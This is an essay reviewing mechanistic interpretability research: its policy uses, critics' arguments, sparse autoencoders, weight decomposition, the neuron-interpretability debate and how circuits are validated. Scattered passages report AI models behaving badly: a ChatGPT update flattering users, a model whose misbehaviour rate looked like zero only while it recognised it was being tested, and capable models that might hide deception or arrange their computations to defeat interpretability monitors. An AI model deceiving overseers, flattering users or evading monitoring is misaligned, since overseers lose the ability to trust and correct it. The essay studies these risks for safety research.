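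### What each policy use would demand

Sharkey and colleagues list other policy uses: evaluating and forecasting risks, detecting incidents, explaining decisions, resolving copyright questions, and checking compliance with rules and treaties. Some of these uses require far more from interpretability than others.

Detecting incidents takes the least understanding. An alarm can rely on correlation, but it must use little enough compute to run all the time and must rarely be wrong. If a service handled a million harmless conversations a day and its alarm went off wrongly in one of every thousand, staff would face about 1,000 false alarms daily. They could use the alarm to choose cases for a closer look, but not to shut anything down automatically. They would also have to recheck the alarm whenever the developer updated the model.

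In risk evaluation, finding a danger is much easier than ruling one out. An interpretability method only has to reveal a dangerous capability or tendency that other tests missed, which testers can then try to confirm by other means. Ruling out danger would require showing that the network has no such capability or tendency, even in the parts nobody has explained.

Forecasting a dangerous capability requires an internal sign that appears before the capability does. The sign must also mean the same thing in the next generation of models, which may have a different design, so a detailed account of one existing model is not enough.

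Amodei points out that the law already requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, which keeps opaque models out of mortgage assessment. A person refused a mortgage needs to know what caused that particular decision, in terms they can check and contest. A plausible explanation would be inadequate if the model had reached its answer another way, and so would a general account of how it treats applications.

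A copyright investigator might want to know whether a model's weights contain a copy of a particular book. An interpretability technique would have to distinguish stored text from general knowledge about the book, even for passages that no prompt had yet led the model to reproduce. Most current methods are poorly suited to this because they study activations, which exist only while the model is processing an input.

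Checking compliance is the most adversarial use, since the party under inspection may want to cheat. Inspectors would need access to the model's internals, proof that they were examining the model in use, and a method that works even if the developer tries to defeat it. Under a treaty between rival states, they would presumably have to do this without learning the developer's secrets.

### Too complex, with too little to show

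Other researchers doubt that the field will ever deliver much of this. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather. They think explaining a model by starting from its smallest parts is as mistaken as forecasting rain by following every molecule.

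They also argue that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture its behaviour. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of at least a billion to one. If so short a summary captured the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary has to leave out exceptions, and risks often arise in unusual cases.

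Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's results, reviewing a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts. A months-long study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, found components for one task that worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommend that the field receive fewer resources and that safety strategies assume it will fail.

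Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Saliency maps belong to a neighbouring branch of interpretability, and the disappointing results on sparse autoencoders came from DeepMind's own interpretability team, which shows that the field sometimes corrects itself. The size of models is a strong reason to doubt that one can be explained completely, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model can tell when it is being tested doesn't need a complete explanation. Exceptions are still a problem, because a detector for one property can also fail on unusual inputs.

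Hendrycks and Hiscott also accept internal evidence, but they prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and uses those patterns to control the model. In practice it is close to the probes and steering vectors that DeepMind's pragmatists favour. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that even Amodei's MRI analogy supports their view, since a real MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but does not trace a thought neuron by neuron.

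In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts answers the general argument from complexity with a comparison to biology much like Ho's, adding that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He also disputes the claim that the field has produced nothing useful. For example, he credits the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern) with improvements to state space models, a type of network that competes with transformers.

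Potts concedes much more on safety, where he says he still cannot point to a success story. His test case is the ChatGPT update that flattered its users. People detected the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery or saw warning signs in the model's internals.

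Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk correctly, he would form large teams of people and AIs to attack the model, and rely on them for his main assessments in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. This is a case for letting internal evidence inform decisions now, in the hope that we can rely on it more later. More than a year after Potts wrote, Barez and colleagues still describe the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as "largely untested".

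### One layer among several

Neel Nanda's criticism carries particular weight because he did much to popularise the field and once believed the argument he now rejects. The argument is that interpretability offers a route to highly reliable safeguards because a deceptive model can easily fake its words but not its internal processing. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda replies that its proponents hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. He defines high reliability as roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expects neither approach to achieve it for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough.

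His main difficulty is proving a negative. An investigator who finds no mechanism for deception may simply have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. Researchers also can't check their tools against an independent record of what the network is doing. A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that those tools can't read them.

Even a complete list of a model's features might not show whether the model is dangerous. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) gives the example of a feature that responds to guns, which might belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises a dangerous object. The essay also quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger on the problem that a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has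 no plan for what it would do in a jungle. An inspector who searched such a model for a hidden plot would find nothing, but the model might still seize power when the chance came.

One reader suggested that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no existing explanation accounted for more than roughly 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. Nanda added that many pieces that each made sense might still combine into something unexpected. A third reader argued that people only need to know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. That would be more realistic to measure, but the measurement would still have to mean the same thing in different models.

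Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several. For instance, a probe that needs little compute could run on every conversation and, when it flags one, trigger a check that needs more, such as a second model that reads the first one's chain of thought. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes".

The value of an extra layer depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous cases and their failures are independent, together they miss only 1%, but if both miss the same cases, the second adds nothing. Nanda's argument therefore supports using an internal check that is no more accurate than a behavioural one, provided it makes different mistakes. Relying on the combination requires measuring how often both checks miss the same cases, as well as each check's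 error rate.

### False reassurance

Weak evidence can also do harm if people mistake it for strong evidence. Advocates of AI safety rules often argue that models are black boxes whose reasoning nobody can follow. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told the UK House of Lords in a written submission that recent advances had resolved this problem. Sharkey and colleagues quote the statement and call it false.

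The claim was far from true. One of the field's best-known results at the time was the circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick a name that completes one type of sentence. The firm cited the field's general progress, rather than a scan of any particular model, as a reason to worry less about all models, and legislators without technical advisers would have had trouble checking the claim.

Honest people can also trust interpretability methods too much. A researcher with neuroscience experience, responding to Nanda, worried that developers would become overconfident that their methods catch everything and make decisions on that basis. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, warn of "explanation theater", in which convincing accounts of a model give auditors false confidence but fail under scrutiny. These dangers are greatest when an official treats the absence of a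 warning as proof of safety.

Behavioural tests can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a measured misbehaviour rate of 0% until researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Regulators who ignored internal evidence would therefore still be exposed to false reassurance. It seems better to report, alongside any clean result, how often the same method has missed faults that researchers planted.

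### Informing, justifying and requiring

Few of these critics deny that internal evidence can inform a decision. At this stage it can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because testers can investigate a lead and discard it if they find nothing to support it.

Justifying a decision is harder, partly because other people have to be convinced. Amodei doubts that companies would slow down without compelling evidence of danger, and thinks interpretability is the most likely source of a "smoking gun". But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), thinks a convincing case has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can recognise as bad. If a well-tested tool reported that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, but nobody could understand why even after an explanation, he doubts that decision-makers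 would do anything drastic or expensive in response.

Evidence from a model's internals can still help to build such a case. A tool might lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly harmful, or help to show whether an act of sabotage was deliberate. Greenblatt adds that researchers must not search too hard for such inputs, since enough effort might make any model look bad. Rohin Shah questioned who needed this advice, because he did not think that the value of probing, sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis depended mainly on producing evidence without behavioural support. If Shah is right, the disagreement matters less for current research than for any future regulator who receives a warning based only on a model's internals.

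Greenblatt also mentions that a developer could commit in advance, perhaps in a binding contract, to take a stated action if a detector gave a particular reading. Nobody would then have to be persuaded during a crisis, but the parties would have to agree beforehand on how far to trust the detector.

Sengupta and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs argue for requiring interpretability, which they call a "governance prerequisite". They want developers to build models out of separable parts, with permanent logs that link each decision to the circuits behind it. Auditors, insurers and buyers could then inspect those logs, and regulatory mandates could give companies a reason to produce them. But they also report that the field lacks standard benchmarks, that its tools do not yet scale to frontier models, and that the institutions to use them don't exist at scale. A company could comply with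 such a mandate today by filing circuit diagrams that nobody can verify. Amodei's disclosure rule avoids this problem because it requires companies to say what they did without prescribing a method, but it would also let a company truthfully report that it had not looked inside its model at all.

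## Which parts should a network be divided into?

Sengupta and colleagues want developers to log the circuits behind each decision, but researchers do not agree on what the parts of a circuit are. In the early 2020s, much of the field switched from studying neurons to using learned dictionaries, which have since had problems of their own. Some researchers now divide up the weights instead, or train networks that are easier to divide into parts. In late 2026, a group at Goodfire argued that the field had been wrong to abandon neurons.

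### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a sparse autoencoder has to use a large sample of activations to learn the feature directions and how much of each one a given activation contains.

Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for every latent, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds the dictionary, which has one direction per latent, and adds those directions together in the amounts the encoder gave:

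$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are further numbers that training adjusts. Training tries to make this loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, the second penalizes the use of latents, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. All the directions have length one. Otherwise, training could shrink the second term by making the directions very long and the strengths tiny.

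Suppose an activation has only two entries, (1.6, 1.2), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for "French", (0, 1) for "legal" and (0.8, 0.6) for "cooking". Let $\lambda$ be 0.1 and $b_d$ be zero. The activation is exactly 1.6 of French plus 1.2 of legal, which gives an error of zero and a penalty of 0.28. It is also exactly 2 of cooking, which gives a penalty of only 0.20, so training favours cooking. A strength slightly below 2 gives an even lower total. At 1.95, the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.195, for a total of 0.1975. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder understate strengths a little.

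The encoder has to reach this answer in one step. The directions overlap, so measuring how far the activation points along each one gives 1.6, 1.2 and 2. Subtracting thresholds of 1.6, 1.2 and 0.05 leaves 0, 0 and 1.95, as required. But with the same thresholds, a fainter French signal of (1, 0) comes out as 0.75 of cooking and no French. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so their directions can overlap much less, but the dictionary may have millions of entries.

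Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) and kept only a fixed number of the largest strengths for each activation. This stops the penalty from making the strengths too low, but researchers still have to trade accuracy against sparsity when they choose how many to keep.

### What dictionaries lose

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute.

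The same damage can look small when researchers report it as a rise in loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further improvement takes far more compute as models get better. A dictionary that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. By Bushnaq's estimate, inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than 10% of the compute, and sometimes less than 1%. That estimate was for a dictionary at a single layer, and tracing a circuit through latents requires dictionaries at several layers.

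Gao basically agreed, but proposed also judging dictionaries by whether people can explain when each latent is active. Nanda agreed too, but noted that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute.

Even the part that dictionaries do capture varies between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. About 30% of the latents were shared between runs. The rest may still correspond to something real, since a model could have far more features than one dictionary can hold. But failing to find a dangerous concept in a single dictionary is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

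What a dictionary can represent also depends on the text used to train it. Kissane and colleagues (2024) looked for the direction that a small chat model uses when it refuses a request. Dictionaries trained on chat data could express this direction with a few latents, while those trained on general web text did much worse, presumably because refusals are too rare on the web for a dictionary to learn latents for them.

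Other faults come from the sparsity term. One is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one latent into several. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers at Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary split it into three, one of which responded mainly to the digits. Neither dictionary is wrong, but it's hard to call the latents the network's own units if their number depends on a dictionary size the researcher picks.

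Absorption is worse, because it leaves gaps that a latent's label doesn't reveal. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a latent that seemed to mean "this word starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short". The dictionary also had a latent for "short" whose direction already included the first-letter information, so training favoured using one latent over two. A monitor built on a latent labelled "deception" could have similar gaps, and they would tend to fall on common special cases, because those get their own latents.

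A sparse autoencoder also assumes that each feature is a single direction, present in some amount. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and use it to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. A circle needs at least two dimensions. An autoencoder can cover it with several latents, but the list of latents doesn't record that Sunday is next to Monday.

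*Thinking in Silico*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a vision model in which "rabbit" takes up a few dimensions, with ears in one place and the face in another. Goodfire has also recovered a group of dimensions whose activity shifts as a wolf walks in a video, which suggests that the model tracks the animal, its parts and its position together. A newer kind of dictionary gives each feature several dimensions and can find such groups without labels.

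The most fundamental objection to dictionaries is that they describe activations, not the weights that compute them. Even a perfect dictionary would list what is present at each layer without explaining how the network gets from one layer's list to the next. The stand-in from the Dallas study partly addresses this, because its latents predict a multilayer perceptron's output from its input. But the way it learns to compute that output may differ from the network's. Latents that score well on common measures also don't prove that a network has learned anything, since networks with random weights can yield them too.

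### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey write each of a network's weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how much of one direction ($v_c$) the incoming vector contains and writes a proportional amount of another direction ($u_c$) to the output. The pieces must add up to the original weights, so they don't leave a remainder the way a dictionary does.

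There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method looks for one in which any given input needs few of the pieces. A small helper network predicts how important each piece is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training procedure then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and runs the network. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may be removed, shrunk or left intact. The network's output should hardly change in any of these cases. A separate penalty pushes the importances down.

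The random multipliers make this a demanding test that can detect even a pair of redundant pieces, which activation patching misses when researchers patch one component at a time. Some of the random draws weaken both pieces at once, which changes the output and forces the helper network to raise its estimate for at least one of them.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tried the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered those mechanisms and was less sensitive to its settings than an earlier version of the approach. Toy networks are the right place to start, but success on them doesn't show that the method would work on a chatbot. Training also takes a lot of compute, because the network has to be run repeatedly with different random multipliers, and afterwards someone still has to group the simple pieces into larger mechanisms.

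*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) reports that VPD, a successor from Goodfire, found fewer active pieces in the multilayer perceptrons than there are neurons. If superposition packed many more mechanisms into these layers than they have neurons, one would expect more pieces than neurons. However, the method rewards a short list of pieces, so it could be merging separate mechanisms.

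### Training a network that comes apart

Researchers can also avoid the problem by building networks with few connections. This is how Gao and colleagues made the small readable models that he cites in defence of the ambitious programme. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand is left. Each neuron can then draw on only a few others, so the network is less able to spread a concept across many of them.

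They trained these models on Python code and tested them on simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. A person can check every connection in the circuit for that task. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes the two types. An attention head uses the first neuron to find where the string began and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

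Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply full matrices. Nobody will build a commercial chatbot this way while it takes that much compute. Making the whole network larger while holding down the number of non-zero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

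They also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained it alongside the ordinary model, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two, so that changing a readable part of the sparse model could produce a corresponding change in the ordinary one. The first results were promising, but this approach has the same problem as dictionaries, because the researcher is again studying a substitute for the ordinary model.

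### The argument that neurons were fine all along

Dictionaries, and to a lesser extent the other methods, owe their appeal to the belief that individual neurons are too mixed up to interpret. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped establish that belief while at OpenAI, but rejected it in October 2026. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as an informal working hypothesis, he argues that the evidence that convinced much of the field was misread.

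Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Its most famous neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and almost no neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture and to weak tools that made the neurons look harder to interpret than they were. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary improvements that the field had since adopted to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret.

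Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated things with the same neurons. Cammarata found instead that the small networks had coarser concepts. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds.

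He now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the MIT Technology Review article *"We were looking at it wrong"*. If so, the neuron responded to a single feature, which the researchers had described incorrectly.

Cammarata also revisits a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in an odd combination of neurons so that later layers could recover it. That interpretation requires something in a later layer to pick out the combination, and he now reports that nothing does. This was the only such circuit they published, and he knows of none from anyone else.

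That is a serious gap in the older account, but it doesn't show that superposition is absent from other networks. InceptionV1 is a small image model that predates transformers. The retraining result is strong for the question it addresses, because the experiment changed the architecture while holding size and data fixed. The work includes no equally well-controlled comparison for language models.

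He relies on audits for those. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output. Each neuron in recent models multiplies two quantities computed from the incoming vector, one of which acts as a gate, and the product can have either sign. Strong positive and strong negative values can mean different things, so he counts them separately.

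These numbers differ sharply from older ones. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers gave neurons in a one-layer model interpretability scores out of 14, and the median score was 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models, tools and standards all differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change comes from the networks and how much from what researchers accept as an explanation.

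Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends largely on what counts as one job. When Cammarata looks closely at neurons with apparently unrelated jobs, he usually finds what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

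The history makes that example convincing. Without it, a motivated reader can find a link between almost any two things, and the more loosely "offshoot" is defined, the less the 90% means. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on the threshold for counting weak activations, and that he included a figure mainly because early readers wanted one. He also gives cases where the tools made a neuron's functions look less related than they were. A neuron for the Titanic appeared to have unrelated functions because it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, while the tool looked only at the preceding text.

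### What the Goodfire measurements show

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November with more systematic tests on the Alibaba model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It set out three ways neurons could have turned out to be bad units. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to things that no short description covers, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when the neurons fire (take a strongly positive or negative value).

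Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons matter at once in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer has many small multilayer perceptrons, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This keeps 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). They left intact one further expert, which every token passes through.

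On the scaling curve that DeepMind fitted for its Chinchilla models, cutting training compute to about a third would raise a loss of 2.0 by the same 2.9%. Qwen has a different curve and may start from a different loss, so this only illustrates Bushnaq's warning about small-looking numbers. The drop in performance would still be much smaller than the one the GPT-4 dictionary caused, even though the cut applied to every layer. But the surviving neurons kept their exact values, so the test shows that a model can do without most of its weak activations, not whether anyone can explain the strong ones.

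inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, asking what share of its neurons each needs for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the share falls as the models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. This supports Tigges and colleagues on sparsity as they define it, but it is bad news for anyone hoping to read a large model's reasoning neuron by neuron. A person following a single token would have more to read in each new generation.

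To find out what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced what activates each one and how later parts of the network use its output, then grouped its strong activations into "modes" according to these connections. This works better than grouping them by how similar the texts look, since the network can use a neuron for the same purpose in two very different sentences. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for "tornado".

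AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this a fairly easy test. Few random passages are about Colorado, so even a vague description such as "American places" would do well. A harder test would use passages about Utah. The 95% accuracy also doesn't carry over to searching a large body of text. If a neuron fired in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would produce about 50 false alarms for every real case.

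Simulation is a more demanding test. Researchers disable a neuron, measure the damage to the model, then replace the neuron's activations with values that a judge predicted token by token from the description alone. Tigges and colleagues reversed 73% of the damage they considered restorable, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. This is close to the kind of test Gao asked for, and descriptions that merely sounded good would be unlikely to pass it. But it covers one neuron at a time, and errors of this size could add up badly if researchers replaced thousands of neurons together.

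The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. I think this is good evidence that a description includes something that drives the neuron, but it doesn't rule out that the neuron also responds to something else that the description omits.

### Objections, and a middle position

Cammarata's essay drew extravagant praise and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* reports three objections from the MIT Technology Review article, which came out before the companion paper. Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda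 found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

The companion paper partly answers Potts's first point, since it reports experiments that could have failed. His second point is stronger. Even with a label for every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combine with the attention heads to produce an answer. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could therefore both be roughly right, because researchers can know what most parts respond to and still understand almost none of the computation.

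Cammarata conceded to MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that the good news is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The second point is a large concession, because the case for dictionaries rests on such combinations.

Another objection concerns the texts used to test neuron descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) welcomes the Goodfire work but argues that explanations are most useful in unfamiliar situations, where people most fear bad behaviour, and should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens known to disrupt models' behaviour, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt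 itself. A neuron might well do something different on these inputs than on ordinary text.

Linsefors thinks that each side is right about a different part of the network. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model near its full capacity, but not in the neurons of its multilayer perceptrons, because the stream needs compression much more. She argues that computing with overlapping features at every stage would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the overlap saved.

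If she is right, the Goodfire results don't make dictionaries obsolete, because the residual stream has no neurons to read. Balsam makes a compatible forecast on The Cognitive Revolution. He expects multidimensional dictionaries to suit the residual stream and parameter decomposition to suit attention, while the multilayer perceptrons are already fairly sparse and tractable.

### Experiments that could decide between the accounts

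Superposition and recursive generalization give different, testable explanations for why two things share a neuron. If networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron, the pairings should be arbitrary and get stranger as networks get smaller. If Cammarata is right, the pairings should make sense at every size, and smaller networks should just have broader concepts. To test this, researchers could train one language model design at several sizes on the same text, using several random starting points for each size. They could then show raters pairs of modes from the same neuron, mixed with shuffled pairs from different neurons, without revealing which were which. If raters could not tell the real pairs from the shuffled ones, that would be strong evidence for arbitrary packing. The shuffled pairs also control for generous interpretation, since raters can invent links for those too.

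Even if individual neurons were easy to interpret, the network might also use combinations of them. To find out, researchers need to look for a later component that reads a concept from several neurons when no single neuron stands for it, which the car-and-dog circuit turned out to lack. A probe could suggest candidate combinations. Researchers would then remove just one combination, leaving the rest of each neuron's activity alone, and see whether behaviour that depends on the concept breaks down. A few dozen clear cases in a modern language model would restore strong support for superposition in the multilayer perceptrons. A thorough search that found none would favour Cammarata, though less decisively, because the search might have missed them.

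Choosing units for practical work requires comparing them directly. Researchers could describe the same layers of one model using neurons, latents and pieces of the weights, allowing each method the same total length of description. They would then simulate all the parts at once from those descriptions and express the drop in the model's performance as lost training compute, both on ordinary text and on the unusual material that testingthewaters lists. If neurons did as well as latents, there would be little reason to train a dictionary for those layers. If every method did badly on the unusual material, that shared failure would matter more than the choice of parts, because that is where a safety team would most need the descriptions.

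## How can an explanation of a network be shown to be true?

However researchers divide a network into parts, they need evidence that their explanation of those parts is true and not just plausible. Much of the work on this problem concerns circuits, because a claim about a circuit is specific enough for a test to disprove.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

Researchers first write many prompts for a task that a computer can score automatically, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are parts such as neurons or attention heads, and whose edges are the routes by which one part's output reaches another. They intervene on one node or edge at a time, usually by activation patching, and keep those that change the answer most. They can't test every combination, since even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have more than $10^{43}$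 possible subsets.

The team that found the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small judged it by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Let $M$ be the whole network, $C$ the circuit, and $F(X)$ the average performance on the task when only the parts in $X$ work normally and researchers overwrite all the others. The circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the network:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \approx 0$$

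The name-picking circuit kept about 87% of the model's average preference for the right name. Preserving that preference is a weaker sense of "faithful" than matching the network's intermediate steps.

A circuit is complete if damage to it has the same effect as the same damage to the network. For every set of parts $K$ inside the circuit,

$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

A circuit that leaves out backup heads fails this test, because the network survives damage that the circuit does not.

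Minimality means that every part of the circuit contributes something. For each part $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other parts such that, once $K$ is removed, removing $v$ as well clearly changes the circuit's performance. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version, in which removing any single part must make the circuit match the network less closely.

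All of these scores depend on how researchers overwrite a part. Later parts need some number as input, so researchers replace the original value with zero, an average over some set of texts, or the value from another prompt. The part may never output zero in normal use, so the network may fail because the input is strange rather than because it has lost information. An average over the task's own prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common. The same circuit can therefore have several faithfulness scores.

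### Two circuits for one function

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much this matters. Suppose it has four hidden neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One hidden neuron fires if at least one input is on (OR), one if both are on (AND), one if only the first is on, and one if only the second is on. The output neuron subtracts the AND neuron's value from the sum of the other three and fires if the result is above 0.4.

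| First input | Second input | OR | AND | First only | Second only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher keeps the OR and AND neurons and sets the other two to zero. The totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0, which are all correct, so the researcher concludes that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". A colleague keeps the two "only" neurons instead, gets the same totals, and concludes that it checks for "just the first, or just the second". Both circuits have two neurons, and each makes mistakes if either neuron is removed. Faithfulness and the simpler kind of minimality therefore can't be used to choose between them.

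The two explanations imply different results if someone edits the network. If a developer disabled the OR neuron, the first explanation implies that the output would never fire, and the second that nothing would change. The second is right. But if the developer disabled the AND neuron, the network would wrongly fire when both inputs were on, as only the first explanation implies.

Both circuits fail the completeness test, because the network can lose either the OR neuron or an "only" neuron without making a mistake. Only the full set of four neurons passes, which is correct here because the network does the same job twice. But in a large model, the same standard could require so many backup parts that nobody could understand the circuit. The number of sets $K$ also doubles with every part added to the circuit, so researchers can test only a sample of them.

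Now suppose the researchers overwrite the unwanted neurons with their averages over the four inputs instead of with zero. In either circuit, this adds 0.5 to every total, so the output always fires. Although the network is the same, both circuits go from perfect to right only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

The example also shows how a good average can hide complete failure on particular inputs. A circuit containing only the OR neuron is wrong whenever both inputs are on, but if that happens in one test out of 100, the circuit still agrees with the network 99% of the time. With graded scores, errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose the network scores the right name 3 points above the wrong one on each of two prompts, while the circuit scores it 6 points above on one and 0 on the other. Both average 3, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful. Researchers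 would notice the errors only if they looked at the spread across individual prompts, which matters a lot to a safety tester worried about rare cases.

### Many explanations can pass

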